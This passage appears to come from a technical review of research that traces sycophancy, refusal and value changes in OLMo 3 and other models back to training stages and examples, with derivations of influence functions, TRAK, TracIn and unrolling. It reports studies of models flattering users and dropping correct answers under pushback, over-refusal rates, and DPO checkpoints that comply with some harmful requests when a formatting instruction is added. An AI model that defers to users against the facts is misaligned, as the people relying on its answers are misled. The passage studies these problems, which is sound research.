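OLMo 3 is a clearer exception. Its opinion sycophancy rises by 13.9 points after SFT, with 2.2 points from DPO and 11.7 from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also adds more than SFT, which contributes 8.0 points. To trace this behavior, it makes sense to start with the reinforcement learning stage, although neither the usual account nor the paper's overall conclusion would suggest doing so. The judge model that scores answers to general chat prompts in that stage may be one cause, but the comparison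 cannot separate its effect from the rest of the stage.

For OLMo 3, DPO raised the ELEPHANT average by 4.0 points. The average excludes two rates, measured on the Reddit posts, that changed much more. The share of responses that avoid direct guidance rose by 18.1 points, and the share that accept the writer's framing fell by 17.2.

Small differences also deserve caution because each pipeline has only one official training run. The confidence intervals in these studies therefore reflect the choice of questions but not the variation between runs.

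### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Blank and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints and found that the rate of giving up a correct answer rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. They conclude that the behavior emerges during DPO and link it to the models that wrote the preference answers. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points, from a much higher starting level.

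The two studies found changes in the same direction, including for Tülu 3, where both found a fall during DPO. They differ in how strongly they challenge the model. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and 11 challenges of varying force, such as telling the model that it is wrong and should admit the mistake. The SycEval rebuttals always include a wrong answer, and half of them support it with a made-up argument or citation. If strong pressure already overturns most answers after SFT, DPO has less room to raise the rate. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it.

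Yao and colleagues offer a way to take such measurements apart. In a multiple-choice question, let $p(a)$ be the probability of the model's own answer and $p(x)$ that of the answer the user suggests. The model's lead, and the push that a suggestion gives, are

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a base model with a gap of 1 switches when a suggestion pushes it by 1.5. A post-trained model with a gap of 4 keeps its answer under a push of 3, even though that push is twice as large. A falling switch rate can therefore mean that the model became more certain without becoming less deferential to the user.

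This happens in practice. Across 13 checkpoints from five model lines, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty. Every base model already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and post-training mostly preserved how it ranked sources, such as a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base did at the same level of certainty. For Tülu 3, this tendency to give way was highest after SFT and fell during DPO, which matches the other two studies.

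Huang and Cai reach a different conclusion from Yao and colleagues about when in training models start to yield in conversation. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines and wrote the model's initial answer themselves, so that every checkpoint defended the same position. In OLMo 3 7B, at the end of the first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion raised the reversal rate by 24 points over a neutral turn. After 2,000 steps of mid-training, the increase was 59 points. Instruction data enters during mid-training, and a comparison that starts from the released base model misses this jump. The two studies may disagree because a model might defend its own answer harder than one written for it, or because Yao and colleagues did not test OLMo 3.

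Huang and Cai also asked which individual questions a model yields on. They used each earlier checkpoint to predict the final model's pattern across 240 moral questions, after accounting for answers that change without pressure. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, predicting from the base model removed less than a tenth of the remaining error, compared with about half for the SFT checkpoint and about 92% for the DPO checkpoint. So the average amount of yielding rose in mid-training, but SFT and DPO largely determined which questions the model yields on. A developer would probably need to look at a different stage to explain why a model yielded on a particular question than to explain its overall rate of yielding.

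### Projecting datasets onto a sycophancy direction

To connect stages to data, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that represents sycophancy. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, and recorded the activations at one layer for the answer that agrees with the user, $\mathbf{a}(p, c_+)$, and for the one that does not, $\mathbf{a}(p, c_-)$. The direction is the average difference:

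$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i}\big[\mathbf{a}(p_i, c_+) - \mathbf{a}(p_i, c_-)\big]$$

A training example's score is the projection of its average activation $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x)$ onto this direction, after subtracting the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ over a sample of all the training data:

$$s(x) = (\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

| Average score | Pretraining | SFT | Preference data |
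|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 (substitute data) | +0.014 | +0.001 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

SFT and preference data score about the same for SmolLM3. In the other two model families, SFT data scores higher in one and preference data in the other. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family are SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT is the larger source of the behavior.

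The scores show resemblance, but they don't establish that the high-scoring datasets caused the sycophancy. Nobody removed those datasets and trained again. The top datasets also tend to involve personas, named individuals and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Steering strongly along the direction made models answer "Agree" even where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. In OLMo 3, adding the direction to the activations raised the sycophancy of open-ended answers only from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale, although subtracting it lowered the score by 11 points.

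Counting examples is also a weak guide. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a pair's average resemblance to sycophancy is a poor measure of how strongly the pair affects the model. The comparison that matters for DPO is between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones scored higher in all three families. Developers release the prompts for reinforcement learning but not the answers the model wrote, so that stage has no scores. It is also the stage where OLMo 3's opinion sycophancy rose most.

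### Safety-related values in OLMo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies the same stage-by-stage approach to a broader target. It covers five OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, including the Think SFT checkpoint that Yang and colleagues skipped. The test has 43,960 queries, each of which brings two values into competition, out of 265 values in total. A judge model compares each response with a scale of sample answers and decides which value it favors more. The researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each value a score $s$ such that

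$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of their contests. The scores are relative, so a value's score can drop because others rose.

The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose in SFT and then fell in DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose in DPO. Reinforcement learning had little effect on this ranking but produced the largest rise in opinion sycophancy, so the stage to search depends on the behavior, even within one model.

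Much of the apparent change in values may be a change in refusals. For some values, such as caring about intellectual property, the sample answers that express them most strongly are refusals, so a model that refuses more will appear to hold those values more strongly, whatever else has changed. The researchers wrote a second test with queries and sample answers that avoid refusals, but the value changes still correlated somewhat with refusal. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, attributes most of the change during DPO to the model refusing less often.

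Other measurements are consistent with this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that between OLMo 3 7B's SFT checkpoint and its final Instruct version, over-refusal in English fell from 27.5% to 12.9%, while the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 2.2%. The confidence intervals overlap for harmful requests but not for over-refusal. This comparison covers DPO and reinforcement learning together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) links weaker safety behavior more directly to the preference data, reporting that a model trained on that data resisted jailbreaks less well than the SFT model. Goodfire describes a similar change in OLMo 2 7B. When harmful requests also include a formatting instruction, the DPO checkpoint complies with some that the SFT checkpoint refuses.

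The values study also tried to predict the changes without training. For DPO, it takes the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers, projects it onto a direction for each value and averages over the dataset:

$$\hat{\Delta}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{a}(y_{c,i}) - \mathbf{a}(y_{r,i})\big)\cdot \mathbf{v}$$

Sun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 would be a perfect match) between predicted and actual changes for OLMo 3's DPO stage. They suspect the method mostly picks up the fall in refusals. Across more models and datasets, the correlations were generally positive, but the longer study calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests the signal is spread through the data.

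The formula failed in one case, where a model became less safe after training on a set of harmlessness comparisons, even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen answers were still less safe than what the model would have written itself, which the formula doesn't account for.

### A stage can reveal what earlier data created

Suppose a harmful behavior appears only if the pretraining data contains certain documents and the model then goes through SFT. The rates below are invented.

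| Pretraining data | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| With the documents | 5% | 40% |
| Without the documents | 5% | 5% |

A developer normally has only the first row. The stage comparison attributes all 35 points to SFT, but removing the documents from pretraining would prevent the rise just as well as skipping SFT. The comparison correctly measures the effect of SFT, but only for a model pretrained on those documents.

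Something like this may apply to safety behavior, for example if fine-tuning brings out a persona that the model learned in pretraining. Activations give some evidence about such precursors. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds that base models already have a weak direction for biased answers, and that post-training strengthens it three- to fivefold and reorients it. Whether post-training creates the bias or brings it out depends partly on how those terms are defined.

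A tendency that enters during SFT may also come from another model's preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that more advanced models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote much of the SFT data. Reward models, which score answers during some kinds of post-training, can also inherit values from other models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences in values among ten reward models, depending on the language model each one started from.

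Filling in the missing row of the table requires new training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a design called cross-tuning, which takes less compute because it requires no new pretraining. The study fine-tunes two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, then measures 32 cognitive biases in each of the four combinations. Biases should be similar across models that share instruction data if that data creates them, or across models that share a pretrained model if pretraining does. As its title implies, the study favors pretraining as the main source. Swapping two sets of safety data in the same way would show whether a change in refusals depends on the data or on the model trained on it.

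## Scores computed from the final model

Once researchers have used a stage comparison to narrow the search to one set of data, they can score its examples one by one. The scores that take the least compute require only the finished model, the training data and a measure of the target behavior. Most are based on the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining.

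### Reweighting one example

The derivation changes an example's weight slightly and follows the best parameters as they move. Give example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$r(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N} L(z,\theta)\Big]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary optimum $\theta^*$. At $\epsilon = -1$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of $J$, which amounts to deleting it. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

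$$\nabla J(r(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla L(z, r(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon$ to zero brings in the Hessian $H$:

$$H\,\frac{dr}{d\epsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dr}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Extending this straight line to $\epsilon = -1$ gives the change in the parameters, and the gradient of the behavior $f$ converts it into a change in behavior:

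$$f\big(\theta(D\setminus\{z\})\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

As with the leave-one-out effect, a negative value means that the example raises the behavior. Many papers use a loss for $f$, which reverses the meaning of the sign.

Suppose a model has one parameter and three training examples with targets 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance to the target. The optimum is the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the third example is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula predicts that deleting it moves the parameter by −1. The true change is −1.5, because the new optimum is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula's linear approximation underestimates the change because the deleted example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, the error would be about 0.1%.

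The derivation rests on four assumptions that large language models generally violate:

- The optimum is unique. Otherwise, retraining could end at a different one.
- Training has converged, so the slope at the final parameters really is zero. Developers usually stop earlier.
- The curvature matrix has an inverse, which requires the loss to curve in every direction.
- The order of the data is irrelevant. $J$ is a plain average, so nothing in the formula records when the model saw an example.

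### Approximating the curvature

In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. $G$ never curves downward, but it can still be flat, so they add a small constant $\lambda$ in every direction. This is called damping:

$$s(z) = \nabla f^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

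Damping limits how much weight the score gives to flat directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Curvature in a direction | Weight without damping | Weight with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 0 | infinite | 10 |

$G$ is still far too large to store. A method called K-FAC ignores the curvature between layers and approximates each layer's block by a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs $a$ and one for the gradients $\delta$ at its outputs:

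$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. K-FAC gets this reduction by assuming that inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions of the factors' product but measures the gradients' actual size along each one. Roger Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 on language models with up to about 50 billion parameters.

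*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each shortcut reduces the accuracy of the scores, using a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian and about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave more accurate scores. In most settings, the largest share of the curvature error came from the wrong scaling that EK-FAC corrects. Early in training, though, replacing the Hessian with $G$ caused only 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the loss in score quality. This replacement may therefore be risky for models whose training stops well short of convergence, although the test used images of handwritten digits.

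### Projection, gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so each example's gradient takes up 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Storing the gradients of OLMo 3 7B Instruct's 2.15 million SFT prompts would take about 30 petabytes.

Random projection shrinks them. Researchers multiply every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand and roughly preserves dot products:

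$$(Pg)\cdot(Pg') \approx g \cdot g'$$

Heo and colleagues choose the directions using EK-FAC and the training gradients, then store only the sign of each coordinate and a scale per layer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, each example needs 116 KB of storage instead of 62 GB. One graphics processor takes a quarter of a second per example, or about six days for 2.15 million. On GPT-2, the method predicted retraining results better than earlier compression methods that used 16 times the storage. For the large models, Heo and colleagues could check only that it agreed with uncompressed EK-FAC.

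The simplest score is the dot product of $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L$ at the last checkpoint, with no correction for curvature. Dividing it by the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which keeps examples with large gradients from dominating.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the model as linear near its final parameters. The features of each example are its projected gradient $\phi_i$, taken on the log-odds of the correct output, $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of all these features and $\phi_f$ for the target's, the score is

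$$\tau_i = \phi_f^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here a positive score means the example raises the target. TRAK inverts a matrix with only as many rows as the projection has dimensions. It also averages over several independently trained models, which reduces the noise from any one run.

Mengzhou Xia and colleagues designed LESS in 2024 to choose instruction data. They briefly train a small set of added parameters on a sample of the data and save a few checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compute the cosine similarity between the update that the Adam optimizer would make on a training example and the gradient on a few examples of the desired skill. The score is the sum of these similarities, weighted by the learning rate. Because the checkpoints come from a new run, LESS predicts how an example would affect the model if training started now, which may differ from its effect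 in the original run.

### A differentiable target for refusal

Tracing refusal with gradients requires a smooth proxy for the refusal rate. A workable one takes $M$ harmful prompts, writes one refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$ and one compliant answer $y_{\text{com}}$ for each, and compares their log-probabilities:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref},j}\mid x_j) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{com},j}\mid x_j)\big]$$

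An example's score for this target is its score for the refusals minus its score for the compliant answers. Without the subtraction, an example that makes both answers more likely, perhaps by teaching a polite tone, would look like a cause of refusal. Models word refusals in many ways, so researchers should use existing checkpoints to confirm that $f$ rises and falls with the measured refusal rate.

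In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of contrast on grammar and facts. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given feature. They kept the test items that only the full model got right and looked at the ten top-scoring training sentences for each. With the best method, up to 86% of those sentences had the feature for constructions like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC did best on grammar, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. For two of the four grammatical features, scoring the correct sentence without subtracting the incorrect one was not enough.

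Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the most influential sentences that lack the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Tracing refusals may likewise turn up influential examples that contain no refusal.

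A model's confidence can distort the scores too. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the ordinary gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient. A target built only from refusals would therefore give almost no weight to prompts that the model refuses with near certainty. Subtracting the compliant answers prevents this, because those answers are unlikely and their gradients do not shrink. On the training side, the factor $1 - p$ still shrinks the gradients of the tokens that the model has learned best.

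Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed the factor by using log-odds gradients throughout. On a benchmark of real facts, they deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. With the largest deletions, the change increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK's ranking. For EK-FAC's ranking, the drop increased from 30% to 46% when they also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Log-odds are not the loss that the model trained on, so the change departs from the derivation above, but it identified influential documents better.

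### Scores for preference pairs

For a preference pair, the example's gradient is the gradient of the DPO loss. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $m$ for the margin. Then

$$s(\text{pair}) = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla f^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}(g_c - g_r)$$

If the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, $g_c - g_r$ usually points the same way as the gradient of the refusal target. The score is then negative, so deleting the pair should make the model less likely to refuse. Swapping the two answers' labels reverses the score's sign.

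Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used this formula without the curvature term to score 5,000 training pairs by their influence on the loss on 3,000 validation pairs. They split the training pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third. The lowest-scoring third made the model worse at ordering new pairs. The highest-scoring third helped at first, but the model then overfitted. The middle third worked best. This is evidence against choosing training data by the highest score, but it is less of a problem for tracing, which aims to find the pairs that affect a target most. Scoring took about 10 hours for a 1-billion-parameter model.

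Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with larger margins tended to have higher, more helpful scores, with a correlation of 0.67 for one model. This happened even though the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the model learns a pair. The likely reason is that the weight affects only the magnitude of a score. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have large weights, but many of them conflict with the validation data and so have strongly negative scores.

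A log-odds correction might restore the scores of learned pairs. The DPO loss is $-\log p$ with $p = \sigma(m)$, so the factor $1-p$ in its gradient is $\sigma(-m)$. Removing this factor leaves the gradient of the margin, $\beta(g_c - g_r)$. Yu and colleagues tested the correction only on facts, so it is unclear whether it would improve traces through preference data.

Curvature may be more useful for finding harmful examples than helpful ones. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) scored pairs of summaries used to train a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that the influence function ranked as most helpful left it at about 56%. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked about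 as well as removing pairs at random. Removing the 10% that the influence function ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

### What goes wrong with several stages

If the same refusal demonstration appears in both the Think SFT data and the Instruct SFT data, the two copies have the same gradient at the final checkpoint. They therefore get the same score, even if the model learned to refuse from one copy and had nothing left to learn by the time it saw the other.

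Repetition in the training data also makes the responsible examples harder to find. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. As this number rose from 1 to 50, the share of true source documents recovered fell from about 90% to under 10% with TRAK and from 70% to 45% with EK-FAC. Safety data often repeats similar refusals, so it may cause the same problem.

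Pooling the data from two stages causes a more basic error. Bae and colleagues point out that it treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, although they may have moved away from the optimum for the first. Suppose a model has one parameter, which fifty examples in stage 1 pull toward 0 and fifty in stage 2 pull toward 1. If the loss is half the squared distance and each stage runs to convergence, the parameter ends at 1. The gradient there is 1 for every stage 1 example and 0 for every stage 2 example.

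| Data deleted | Change predicted by adding up the scores | True change |
|---|---|---|
| All of stage 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| All of stage 2 | 0 | −1 |

The scores assign all the influence to the data that had no lasting effect. Real models keep more of what they learned early, so the error would rarely be this large.

Researchers can avoid pooling by scoring each stage separately, using its own last checkpoint, data and loss. The score for an SFT example then applies only to the SFT model and doesn't show whether the effect survived DPO.

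### The fragility debate

Researchers had doubts about influence functions before anyone applied them to large language models. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues called them fragile, because the estimates often disagreed with leave-one-out retraining and depended on the network's depth, the regularization and the choice of test example. Later researchers attributed part of the disagreement to the tests. According to Hong and colleagues' review of the debate, Jacob Epifano and colleagues traced some of it to how the earlier study set up its evaluation. Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues attributed much of the leave-one-out error to random variation between training runs.

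Poor numerical solutions were another cause. Koh and Liang had computed the product of the inverse curvature and a gradient $v$ by repeating a small correction:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)\,x_k - v\big]$$

The sequence converges to the right answer, but this can take thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after $K$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha K)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.1, which is enough to suppress the flattest directions. Without those directions, the scores predicted the results of retraining much less well.

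Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction and needs only a few hundred steps. They tested it by retraining on random halves of the data and comparing the predicted ranking of the results with the actual ranking. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings and often reached 0.6 when they averaged scores over several training runs. For one image classifier, it rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. The largest language model in these tests was GPT-2. Outsiders studying a released model usually can't average scores this way because they have only one training run.

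The choice of data for estimating the curvature also adds noise. For an image classifier, *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (Koh, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) replaced random samples with ones that better represented the model's predictions. This gave equally good results with 900 examples instead of 1,300.

So part of the fragility came from bad approximations and noisy tests, and better computation reduces it. But better computation does not help with staged training, because even an exact inverse would give the wrong answer in the two-stage example above.

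### A different, local question

In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions are a poor estimate of leave-one-out retraining but a good estimate of something else, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the actual final parameters $\theta^s$, whether or not they are an optimum:

$$r_{\text{local}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 + \frac{\epsilon}{N}L(z,\theta)\Big]$$

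$D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from its prediction at $\theta^s$. The second term keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. With $\epsilon = -1$, the model fits $z$ worse while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

The first two terms have zero slope at $\theta^s$, and their combined curvature there is $G + \lambda I$. Repeating the derivation from the start of this section therefore gives

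$$\frac{dr_{\text{local}}}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

This is the practical formula, including damping, and it requires neither convergence nor a unique optimum. The score measures how the target behavior would shift if the finished model partly unlearned one example, rather than what would have happened if the model had never seen it.

Scores computed from the final model are useful for finding examples that conflict with the rest of the data, such as swapped preference labels, and for shortlisting examples from the last training stage for a removal test. A score near zero does not rule an example out, because the model may have learned it so well that its gradient vanished. The size of the scores is also less reliable than their order. In a 2019 study of groups of examples, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that predicted and actual effects ranked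 the groups similarly but could differ greatly in size. The scores are therefore better suited to choosing which group of refusal pairs to remove than to forecasting how far the refusal rate will fall.

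## Scores that follow the whole training run

Scores computed from the final model don't account for when the model trained on each example. Other methods track an example's effect from the step where the model trained on it to the end of the run. These methods need data saved during training, such as intermediate checkpoints or gradients, but they can treat SFT and preference training as separate stages.

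### Removing an example from a single step

Suppose a model trains with plain gradient descent for $T$ steps. At step $t$ it has parameters $\theta_t$ and trains on the batch $B_t$ with learning rate, or step size, $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Now repeat the run from the same starting point, with the same batches in the same order, but leave example $z$ out of the update at step $s$. If the new run ends at $\theta'_T$, the step-specific effect of removing the example is

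$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls this trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. Under this definition, two copies of a refusal demonstration can have different effects if the model sees them at different times.

Repeating the run for every example would cost far too much, but a short derivation gives an estimate from the original run alone. Let $d_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ be the difference between the two runs. Right after step $s$, the new run lacks one example's share of the update:

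$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

After that, both runs use the same batches, but at slightly different parameters. The two batch gradients differ by about $H_t d_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, so

$$d_{t+1} \approx d_t - \eta_t H_t d_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, d_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applying this rule up to the last step, and using the gradient of $f$ to turn the change in parameters into a change in behavior, gives

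$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\Big] \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

A negative value again means the example raises the behavior. The example's gradient is taken at the step when the model trained on it, and the product in brackets describes how later training alters the resulting change. In a direction with curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the change by $1 - \eta h$, which is the overwriting described earlier.

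Researchers call this unrolling. Unlike influence functions, it does not assume that training has converged to a unique optimum. The main obstacle is storage, because the formula uses the model's parameters at every step. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision, so saving every step of a 2,000-step run would take 28 TB. When Bae and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, exact unrolling had only been applied to models with up to 300,000 parameters.

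### Ten steps toward refusing, then ten toward complying

A model with one parameter shows why the order matters. The parameter starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared distance to a target. The model trains for ten steps toward 1, which stands for refusing, and then ten steps toward 0, which stands for complying. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the parameter reaches 0.651 halfway through and falls back to 0.227 by the end.

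| Change in the final value | Remove one refuse step | Remove one comply step |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | −0.0135 | +0.0252 |
| Unrolled formula | −0.0135 | +0.0252 |
| Influence function on the pooled data | −0.0386 | +0.0114 |

The curvature is 1 everywhere, so each later step multiplies a change by 0.9. Refuse step $k$, counting from 0, has a gradient of $-0.9^k$ and $19-k$ steps after it:

$$0.1 \times (-0.9^k) \times 0.9^{19-k} = -0.1 \times 0.9^{19} = -0.0135$$

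The step number cancels out because the earliest refuse steps move the parameter furthest, but more steps follow them and shrink that movement. The same calculation for any comply step gives $0.1 \times 0.651 \times 0.9^{9} = 0.0252$.

The influence function treats 0.227 as the joint optimum of all 20 examples. The gradient there is −0.773 for a refuse example and 0.227 for a comply example, and dividing by 20 gives the values in the table. By these values, a refuse step appears to matter more than three times as much as a comply step, but a comply step actually matters almost twice as much as a refuse step. A large gradient at the end of training means the model fits the example badly, which can happen because later training has overwritten it.

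The unrolled formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic and only one step changes. It is less accurate for groups of steps. The scores of the ten refuse steps add up to −0.135, but removing all ten steps would keep the parameter at 0, a change of −0.227.

### TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley: credit for each step

The simplest method of this kind leaves out the product of later steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which estimates how much the loss on a test example $z'$ fell each time the model trained on $z$, and adds up the results:

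$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

A positive score means the example lowered the loss. If the model trains on one example per step and the scores use the exact change in loss instead of the gradient approximation, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in loss over the run.

TracIn correctly describes the path of the parameter in the example above. The refuse steps raised the parameter by 0.651 in total and the comply steps lowered it by 0.424, which leaves 0.227. But these credits poorly predict the effect of removing a step. The first refuse step gets a credit of 0.100, more than seven times the effect of removing it, because the credit leaves out what the next 19 steps do.

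Pruthi and colleagues argue that credit assigned over the course of training is sometimes a better measure, because leave-one-out can give near-duplicate examples no credit. In the earlier toy dataset with two identical refusal demonstrations, TracIn would give 60 points to whichever copy came first in training.

The practical version of TracIn scores every example at each of a few saved checkpoints. For a small digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than scores from the last one, because gradients shrink as the loss flattens. Pruthi and colleagues also mislabeled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. They found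 more mislabeled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabeled trucks with a later one. However, Bae and colleagues say it is unclear how TracIn relates to the results of retraining.

In-Run Data Shapley calculates similar credits while the model trains. For each training step, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, estimate how each subset of the batch would have changed the loss on a validation set. They divide the credit for that step among the examples using the Shapley formula, then add up each example's credits over the run. With a first-order (linear) approximation of the change in loss, an example's Shapley value for a step is exactly its term in the TracIn sum. A second-order version adds curvature, which accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch. For GPT-2, the error in the predicted change per step was generally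 below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order version.

The first-order version adds almost no running time, because it reuses quantities that training computes anyway. However, developers must choose the validation data before training starts. They could track a known set of harmful requests this way, but they would have to train again to investigate a behavior they discovered only after release.

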